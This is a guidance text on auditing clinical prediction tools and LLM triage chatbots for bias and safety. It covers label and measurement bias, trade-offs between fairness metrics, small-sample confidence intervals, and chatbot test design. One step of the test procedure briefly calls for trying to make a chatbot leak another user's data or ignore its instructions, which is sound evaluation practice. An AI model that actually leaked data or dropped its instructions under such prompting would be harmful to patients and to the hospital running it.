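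The hospital should also decide before testing how large a gap between groups it will accept. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage by language models, registered its fairness thresholds before testing any model. The invented hospital might require sensitivity in each main group to be no more than 10 percentage points below that of all other patients.

### When the outcome label is wrong

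Label bias occurs when a model learns to predict a poor substitute for what matters, one that is worse for some groups than for others. In the best-known example, which the California Department of Justice cited in its letter to HHS, healthcare costs stood in for medical need.

Many American health systems used commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Researchers could rarely see how these products worked. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one widely used product's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with patients' later health. The study covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full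 paper in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggested several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the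 health system and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. The researchers also trained three new models, and the choice of label alone made a large difference:

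| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and costs, and the new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

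Doctors corrected little of the problem themselves. They made many of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. A hospital should not assume that having a clinician check each result will remove a tool's bias.

Two common checks would have missed the bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of those selected, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them in a comparison of selection rates. The algorithm would also have passed a calibration check against costs. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that an audit must compare predictions with an independent measure of need.

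*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* applies the lesson to any tool by checking whether its prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. A hospital may be able to compare candidate labels without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for doing so and tests it on costs and chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients.

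The invented hospital uses a confirmed diagnosis as the label. Doctors may miss the illness more often in patients who need an interpreter, so this label can also be biased, though it seems safer than cost. Suppose 100 such patients are ill in a year and doctors diagnose 80 of them. The tool flags 64 of the 80, but only four of the 20 whom doctors missed. The audit would report a sensitivity of 80%, because it counts only the diagnosed patients as ill, but the true figure is 68%. To look for missed cases, the hospital can check whether patients it sent home later died or returned with the illness, and compare those rates between groups.

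### When an input is less accurate for some patients

Equipment can introduce measurement bias. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by passing light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that NHS England had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared the readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive care patients and measured skin tone with an optical instrument.

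At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. Because of this small difference, each device missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin, although it also gave them fewer false alarms. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings from patients with dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin, depending on the device.

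The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy did not reveal this. It combines all errors into one average, which showed no clear pattern by skin tone. The international standard relies on that average and requires readings from only 10 people. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft, recommends new performance tests partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. According to Martin and colleagues, the draft would still allow a difference of 1.5 points, about the largest they found.

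The study does not show how the invented hospital's oximeters perform, because it tested cheap home models on critically ill patients. It is also less clear how much harm such errors cause. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that undetected low oxygen is probably more common in Black than White patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical effects.

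Still, a tool that uses oxygen readings will be affected by their errors. Even if it applies the same formula to everyone, it could give a patient with dark skin a lower risk score than an equally ill patient with light skin. The invented hospital can check for this by comparing oximeter readings with arterial samples taken at about the same time. Patients who have arterial samples tend to be sicker, so the result may not apply to other patients. Comparing groups by recorded ethnicity is also imprecise, because ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin tone.

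Skin tone is just as hard to classify when auditing software that reads photographs of skin. Many researchers use the Fitzpatrick scale, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone and that other work has questioned whether its results are repeatable.

The hospital should also compare how often, and how late, each input arrives across patient groups. If patients who need an interpreter wait longer for a blood test, the tool will score them later. If staff record fewer of their symptoms, the tool will score them using less information.

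### Three measures that cannot all be equal

With a sound label and sound inputs, the hospital can compare errors. Three measures are the most useful:

- **Equal sensitivity:** the tool flags the same share of ill patients in every group. Researchers also call this equal opportunity.
- **Equal false positive rates:** the tool flags the same share of patients without the illness in every group. When sensitivity is equal too, researchers speak of equalised odds.
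- **Calibration within groups:** the same output means the same chance of illness in every group. If the tool only flags patients or leaves them unflagged, its PPV must therefore be the same in every group.

A tool cannot normally satisfy all three if one group is ill more often than another. Rearranging the formula for PPV shows why. With *p* for the proportion of a group who are ill,

false positive rate = sensitivity × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

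If a tool has the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups but prevalence (*p*) differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ, unless it never raises a false alert.

Suppose patients aged 65 or over make 10,000 of the invented hospital's 40,000 visits and 5% of them are ill, compared with 1% of younger patients. The tool has a sensitivity of 85% in both groups. The hospital can then have equal false positive rates or equal PPVs, but not both:

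| | 65 or over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Ill patients, and number flagged | 500, of whom 425 | 300, of whom 255 |
| **With equal false positive rates:** false alerts | 950 (10%) | 2,970 (10%) |
| PPV | 31% | 8% |
| **With equal PPVs:** false alerts | 2,450 (26%) | 1,470 (5%) |
| PPV | 15% | 15% |

In the first case, an alert for an older patient is nearly four times as likely to be right. In the second, an older patient without the illness is about five times as likely to receive a false alert.

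The conflict remains when a tool gives percentages instead of alerts. If its predictions are calibrated in a group, their average equals *p*, the proportion of the group who are ill. Let *a* be the average prediction for ill patients and *b* the average for everyone else. Then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, which gives *p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*). Two groups with the same *a* and *b* must therefore have the same *p*, unless the tool predicts perfectly.

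This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether people will reoffend after release. A paper in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader recounts how the news organisation ProPublica accused the developer of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. The developer replied that the score was calibrated. Each side used a different measure of fairness, and the score could not have satisfied both.

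The same thing happens in emergency departments. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* evaluated a model that predicts which patients will make an unplanned return within 72 hours, and described its sensitivity, about 80% to 83% in every group, as equitable. But 6.5% of patients aged 18 to 40 returned, compared with 27.4% of those over 65, and the published figures imply false positive rates of about 16% in the younger group and 39% in the older one. That difference may not matter much if flagged patients get a helpful phone call, but if they are kept in hospital longer, many older patients would stay unnecessarily.

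### Which measure matters most for triage

Equal sensitivity should usually come first for a tool that decides who sees a doctor immediately. A false alert at the hypothetical hospital takes about ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed case can mean late treatment for a life-threatening illness. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* still describes the choice of measure as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

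Sensitivity alone can mislead a bias audit because it depends partly on how ill the patients are. If one group tends to arrive later in the illness, with more obvious symptoms, the tool will find a larger share of its cases even if it treats similar patients alike. Comparing similarly ill patients can show whether this explains a gap in sensitivity between groups.

Supporters of calibration also object that a hospital might equalise sensitivity by lowering the threshold for one group. A patient with a 4% risk would then get an immediate assessment while a patient from another group with the same risk would not. A calibrated tool with a single threshold would treat them alike. This objection is strongest when places are scarce, as they were in the care-management programme, because giving a place to a lower-risk patient takes it from a sicker one.

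The hypothetical hospital should use sensitivity as its main measure but report all three. A gap in sensitivity is a reason to look for the cause, but does not by itself justify different thresholds.

### Small groups

A good overall result says little about a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that an overall figure can conceal:

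lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *x*,

where *x* is the group's share of the ill patients. For half the patients and an overall sensitivity of 85%, the answer is 70%. For a tenth of the patients it is below zero, which means that the tool could miss every one of them. At the invented hospital, all 80 ill patients who need an interpreter could be among the 120 that the tool misses. Developers' studies seldom rule this out. Of 545 studies of commercial radiology AI, only 77 gave both results for demographic groups and the number of patients in them.

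Local data may not answer the question quickly either. Patients who need an interpreter make about 1,000 visits a quarter, 10% of the hospital's total, and in 2% of those visits, or 20, the patient is ill. If the tool flags 16 of the 20, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. That range includes both a serious failure and better performance than the developer promised. After a year, with 64 of 80 flagged, the interval narrows to about 70% to 87%.

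These are Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples than the usual formula. For an observed proportion *s* among *n* ill patients, the limits are

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The hospital also needs an interval for the gap between the two groups. Over the year, the tool flags 616 of the 720 ill patients who don't need an interpreter, or 86%. The gap is about 6 percentage points, with an interval from 4 points in favour of patients who need an interpreter to 15 points against them. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes gaps both below and above the hospital's limit of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the hospital would need about 160 ill patients in the smaller group, or two years of records.

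Researchers have misread results from small samples both as evidence of fairness and as evidence of bias. *P-WIN deployment*, a study of a model that warns of deterioration in children's intensive care, reported a sensitivity of 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. It concluded that the model was fair because the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). But the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with a very large gap. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* described a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests as unfair treatment, although one of its outcomes occurred in only one Black patient and another in 12. If a model misses the only patient with an outcome, its sensitivity is 0%, but the confidence interval extends to 79%.

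Even very large studies can have too few cancer cases in some subgroups to audit a tool reliably. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres in London to compare two human readers with one human and a Google AI tool. It found no notable differences between the two arrangements in any subgroup. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer, and the researchers, some of whom worked for Google, acknowledged that this limited the accuracy of the results. The comparison also shows only whether AI changed the results within each group, so if human readers already miss more cancers in one group, a tool that misses just as many in that group would pass.

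Pooling data is often the fastest way to get more cases. If three hospitals like the invented one each find that the tool flags 64 of 80 ill patients who need an interpreter, the combined interval is about 74% to 85%. The hospitals must use the same version, threshold and definition of illness, and they should publish each hospital's results as well as the combined figure. Exchanging counts instead of patient records makes it easier to comply with privacy law.

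A hospital that collects data for longer does not need partners, but the developer may replace the model in the meantime. The hospital can start with several years of stored records if the tool can process them and staff still record the inputs in much the same way.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a tool were equally sensitive in every group, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap at the usual 5% level. The audit report should therefore separate the groups the hospital chose in advance from those it identified later. For each group, it should give the number of ill patients, the number the tool missed, the confidence interval and a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

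### Missing demographic data

A hospital cannot compare a tool's performance across groups it does not record. In Warren and colleagues' study, ethnicity was missing for 5% of women at one centre and 10% at the other. Dropping these women from the analysis would have hidden a possible drop in sensitivity. Among the 83 of them who had cancer, sensitivity was 6 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

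The invented hospital should report patients with missing data as a separate group and calculate how much they could change the results. Suppose the tool missed 10 ill patients whose language nobody recorded. If all 10 needed an interpreter, sensitivity among patients who need one would fall from 80% (64 of 80) to 71% (64 of 90).

The best long-term solution is to ask patients their ethnicity and explain why the hospital wants to know. Guessing it from names or postcodes is quicker, but the guesses will be wrong more often for some groups than others. If the hospital has to use them, it should check them against a sample of patients who have reported their own ethnicity.

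### Whether the tool should use race

Recording race for an audit is much less controversial than using it to calculate a patient's risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* points out that evaluators may need to know patients' race to detect unequal performance.

Critics object to using race as an input because it is a social category and a crude substitute for whatever affects a patient's health. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a respondent who called race a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" and objected to its use as a proxy. Older equations for kidney function, for example, gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney societies recommended an equation without race.

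Supporters of including race in a model argue that groups can differ in their risk of illness for reasons the other inputs do not capture, such as poorer access to earlier care. A model without race may then underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in another. In their view, an accurate prediction serves patients better than a formula that only appears neutral.

Leaving race out does not prevent bias, as the cost algorithm showed. In the same set of responses, an academic organisation warned about the SOFA score, which measures organ failure without using race. The organisation cited studies in which the score mispredicted deaths in a way that would divert resources away from Black patients.

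Models can also infer race from other data. *Bias in vital signs* tested how well models could identify patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. The AUROC was 0.72 with oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line, so the oximeter itself seems to add information about ethnicity.

A hospital can ask the developer to test the model with and without race and report missed cases and calibration for each group. If race makes little difference, the developer should leave it out. If race improves the predictions, the developer should find out what it stands for, such as a faulty oxygen reading or a long delay before coming to hospital, and measure that directly. Until then, the hospital has to choose between a model known to misestimate some patients' risk and one that treats race as a cause of illness. Patients from the affected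 groups should have a say in that choice.

### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The invented hospital should begin by reading the records of the 16 ill patients who needed an interpreter and whom the tool missed. It should compare them with missed patients who did not need one, looking at which inputs were missing, when the blood results arrived and how close each score was to the threshold. The right remedy depends on the answer:

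| Cause | Possible remedy | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The label understates illness in one group | The developer retrains the model on a better label | The new model needs a new validation |
| An input is inaccurate or late | Replace the device or collect the data sooner | Scores may shift, because the model learned from the old readings |
| Predicted risks are too low in one group | Recalibrate that group separately | Group membership becomes an input |
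| The model ranks one group's patients badly | The developer retrains it with more of those patients | Results for other groups may get worse |
| Scores for one group often fall just below the threshold | Use a separate threshold | More false alerts, and unequal treatment of patients with the same risk |
| Nobody can find or fix the cause | Have a nurse review unflagged patients, or stop using the tool for that group | Extra work, or the loss of any benefit |

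Recalibrating a model separately for one racial group makes race part of the calculation, even if the original model left it out. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, found calibration errors of more than 2 percentage points among Black patients and among those whose race was other or unknown. It flagged both groups for recalibration before deployment, but had not adjusted its results for the number of groups it tested.

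Separate thresholds for each group are easy to set up but may only partly close gaps in error rates. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* tested a model that ranked patients by risk about equally well among women and men, with AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.767, but at a single threshold its sensitivity was 62% for women and 93% for men. Separate thresholds reduced the study's combined measure of the gap in error rates from 0.384 to 0.164 for this model, but only from 0.234 to 0.203 for another.

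At the invented hospital, a separate threshold for patients who need an interpreter could do more harm than good. The tool produces about 392 false alerts a year in this group. Suppose a lower threshold doubles that number and finds six more ill patients. Each additional patient found would then add about 65 false alerts. Clinicians who act at a 5% risk would accept no more than 19. Taking blood sooner or calling an interpreter on arrival might find the same six patients without the extra false alerts. In the United States, the hospital should also get legal advice before setting thresholds by race, sex or another protected characteristic.

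Changing how the developer trains the model also has risks. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which penalising unequal results during training made predictions worse within the groups. They also cite work in which corrections that succeeded on the original data often failed on other data. After any remedy, the hospital should repeat the comparison on later records, because an adjustment may close a gap among 80 patients by chance.

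## Testing language models that triage or diagnose

Local validation and the bias audit rely on a tool giving the same score for the same inputs. Language models often don't, so a hospital has to test them differently. Suppose the invented hospital also wants a chatbot on its website that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to stay at home, book an appointment or come to the emergency department.

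### How a language model differs from a risk score

A risk score has a fixed list of inputs, but a patient typing to a chatbot may leave out the most important symptom. Someone also has to decide what the chatbot's free-text reply recommended before scoring it. A reply may give more than one level of urgency, for example by telling a patient with diabetes to see a doctor today, but to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar is high.

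A language model can reply differently to the same message because it usually generates text partly at random. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, a 2024 study, ran ChatGPT twice on the same 150 invented messages to kidney specialists. ChatGPT rated 93% of them correctly both times, but the number of emergencies it recognised rose from 46 of 50 to 49 of 50. A hospital that ran the test only once could have counted either four missed emergencies or one.

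Changing the wording adds more variation. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, also from 2024, separates repeatability (how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated) from reproducibility (how much they vary when the prompt changes but the patient does not). A hospital should measure both. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 scenarios, some of them reworded without changing the clinical situation. Changes to the patient's gender or the tone of the message affected the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording made this worse.

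A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name or appearance. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study, tested two versions of ChatGPT on the details of the same 37 emergency patients. Version 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of them and version 4.0 for eight, but one of those eight was a case that version 3.5 had rated correctly. A new version therefore needs retesting even if it is safer on average.

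### A test procedure

The hospital should test the finished product, including its hidden instructions and any web search, because the underlying model may behave differently on its own. It should record the version and date, and then:

1. Collect cases from its own records, including patients who did not need urgent care. For each case, write an opening message in a patient's words and a list of facts the patient could give if asked. Leave out laboratory results that a patient at home would not have.
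2. Ask three clinicians to rate the urgency of each case independently, without seeing the chatbot's replies. Where they still disagree after discussion, record the range they accept.
3. Let the chatbot ask questions, and answer them from the prepared list.
4. Run each case at least five times, starting a new conversation each time.
5. Change one thing at a time: the wording, the completeness of the history, the language, or the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Include a version in which a relative says the symptoms are nothing to worry about.
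6. Count under-triage separately from over-triage, and record how many levels too low each recommendation was.
7. Try to make the chatbot reveal another user's information or ignore its instructions.

Fluent speakers should write the cases in other languages, because a literal translation may not match how patients describe pain or breathlessness. Changing a demographic detail should not change the recommendation unless that detail affects the medical risk. If the tester removes an important symptom, the chatbot should ask about it. The bias audit's methods for small groups also apply to these comparisons.

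Repeated runs can expose cases that the chatbot gets right only some of the time. Suppose it always recognises 90 of 100 emergencies and misses each of the other ten in half of its runs. In a single run, it would recognise about 95. Over five runs, each of those ten has a 97% chance of being missed at least once.

But a chatbot can also be consistently wrong. Qiu and colleagues ran a small model five times on cases of common acute illness and accepted its diagnoses only for the half of cases where the runs agreed most. About 99% of those diagnoses were correct, compared with 84% for single runs on all cases. The model could still give the same wrong diagnosis on every run when key scan results were missing or the disease was unusual.

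Under-triage needs its own score, as in the bias audit. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that 88.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's recommendations were correct or acceptable. ChatGPT under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of high-risk ones (4 of 50). The high-risk figure was 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Even if the 50 were all independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's 8% would run from about 3% to 19%.

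Researchers have rarely tested security or privacy. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Takahashi, 2026) reviewed 247 evaluations found in a January 2025 search. Of these, 143 assessed accuracy, 17 assessed robustness, two assessed privacy and none assessed security. A hospital doing the seventh step will therefore probably have no published result to compare with its own.

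### What it means to find no missed emergencies

Suppose the chatbot recognises every emergency in the test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a chatbot that misses none of 300 emergency test cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 2,000 people with emergencies used it each year, a 1% miss rate would mean 20 missed emergencies. One miss in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

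The cases must be independent. Running 30 emergencies ten times each produces 300 replies but only 30 cases, so the limit is about 10%, not 1%. The cases must also resemble the emergencies the chatbot will encounter, because testing it on 300 patients with obvious strokes would reveal little about how it handles asthma.

Current care also misses emergencies. Basu's (2026) opinion column, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, cites an audit of 5.3 million visits to American emergency departments. Among patients who later needed a life-saving intervention, initial triage had placed only about two-thirds in the most urgent group. The hospital should therefore compare the chatbot with current care, as it would any other tool.

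### ChatGPT Health and the effect of the answer format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with 60 written cases. They made 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and sex, reassurance from family or friends, and barriers to getting care, which produced 960 replies. According to the study's supplement, the main test ran from 9 to 11 January and the underlying model was GPT-5 mini.

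ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 replies (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 replies concerned one of two illnesses, so the 52% is not an estimate for emergencies in general. Under-triage occurred in 28 of 32 replies about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

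The same caution applies to the good results. In a further test, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 replies about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. If those replies were 128 independent cases, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2%. If they are counted as four cases, one for each illness, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53%.

Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed the replies. For one patient who described thoughts of taking an overdose, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of replies with a changed urgency level from 3.3% to 13.3%. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their data were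 compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it wait for answers to questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this affected the result. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

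| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

With patient-style wording, every under-triaged free-text reply in the emergency cases was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these replies advised same-day care and told the patient to go to the emergency department if a symptom or home test result got worse, but the scale had no level for that advice. The invented hospital should add a "today" level and decide how to score conditional advice before testing begins.

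Free text did better in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies and in none of the 25 multiple-choice replies. There is therefore no simple correction for answer format, so a hospital should test the format its patients will see.

These results weaken the 52% figure, but they don't show that the models triage safely. When the asthma case gave only symptoms and history, the six models recommended emergency care in at most a third of replies in any format. A clinician who audited the replies thought that care within 24 to 48 hours was defensible for that patient, while Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay. The dispute is partly about medicine, so the hospital needs its own clinicians to agree on how urgent such cases are. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test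 ChatGPT Health itself.

### Why people can do worse than the model they use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. The participants were not ill. They read one of ten medical scenarios, then chose what to do and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

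| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Users left out relevant information and missed relevant conditions that the models mentioned. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the relevant history. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of cases, but its users included one in their final answers far less often. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other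 to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. The scripted test above can find dangerous replies but cannot show whether patients will give the right information or follow the advice.

The hypothetical hospital should therefore also ask people without medical training to use the chatbot, and compare them with people using their usual sources. It would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 44% and 56% in the share who choose the right care. Participants should include older people and people who would use the chatbot in a second language.

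### Giving the advice to clinicians instead

When a language model advises a clinician, the clinician can examine the patient and reject bad advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks the record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The reviewers judged written records, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients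 in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patients' outcomes more rigorously. It assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate can be higher with AI while the adjusted odds are lower because the clinics did not contribute equally to the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the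 AI group and 401 to the control group.

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases and partly in 57%. A separate test is needed to determine whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad and so avoid automation bias.

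*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains why it is hard to choose an outcome for trials of these models. Deaths matter more than errors in a record, but they are harder to link to the model because they have many other causes. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Their trial excluded people who needed immediate emergency care, so its results cannot support using the model for emergency triage.

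### Which findings still apply to newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so the accuracy figures describe old products. The findings about people and test methods should stay relevant for longer.

| Study | Models | Likely to change with the model | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health on GPT-5 mini | Which emergencies it misses | Many versions of one case do not make many cases |
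| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.3 and 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and 3.1 | Accuracy in each format | The answer format can change the score |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Accuracy without a user | People leave out symptoms and overlook correct suggestions |
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Share of unsafe advice | Better records may not mean better outcomes for patients |
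| Respiratory test | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | Ranking of the models | Overall accuracy can hide missed high-risk cases |

A newer model might narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found by asking better questions and getting a fuller history, but only a new test with people can show whether it does. The respiratory test used the newest models in the table, but it scored their answers to questions rather than patient outcomes.

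### Using one model to grade another

A thorough test produces more replies than clinicians have time to grade. If the invented hospital used 600 cases in five versions and ran each version five times, it would have 15,000 replies. At one minute each, grading them would take 250 hours. Many researchers instead have a second model score each reply using a scoring guide, called a rubric.

A language model used to grade clinical AI also needs testing. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) compared model graders with physicians, using 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. On diagnoses from a Boston emergency department, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed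 with each other 88% of the time. On a more detailed diagnostic rubric, agreement with physicians was 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude.

No grader was consistently strict or lenient. Claude's scores averaged 17 percentage points below the physicians' on one set of cases and 4 points above theirs on the emergency cases. A hospital therefore can't choose a grader by its general reputation or apply the same correction to every task.

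Buckley and colleagues then trained PrecepTron, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. Training raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61% on the detailed rubric and from 82% to 92% on a set of published diagnostic cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead helped on only some tasks. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including one in which OpenAI's o1 did about as well as internal medicine physicians at diagnosing emergency patients. But a grader trained this way learns the preferences of its physicians, including any mistakes they share.

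Model graders may also favour long or detailed answers, text written by AI, or answers from related models. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three leading models on the four tasks where they could check. In the Penda study, GPT-4.1's grades of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' grades showed 13%, so a hospital that relied on the model's grades would have expected a larger benefit.

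A rubric can be flawed even when the grader applies it correctly. GPT-5 received only about the first 40 words of some difficult published cases. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time, but its top choice was right 12% of the time. A rubric that gives full credit for any long list containing the right diagnosis may therefore reward good guesses from very little information.

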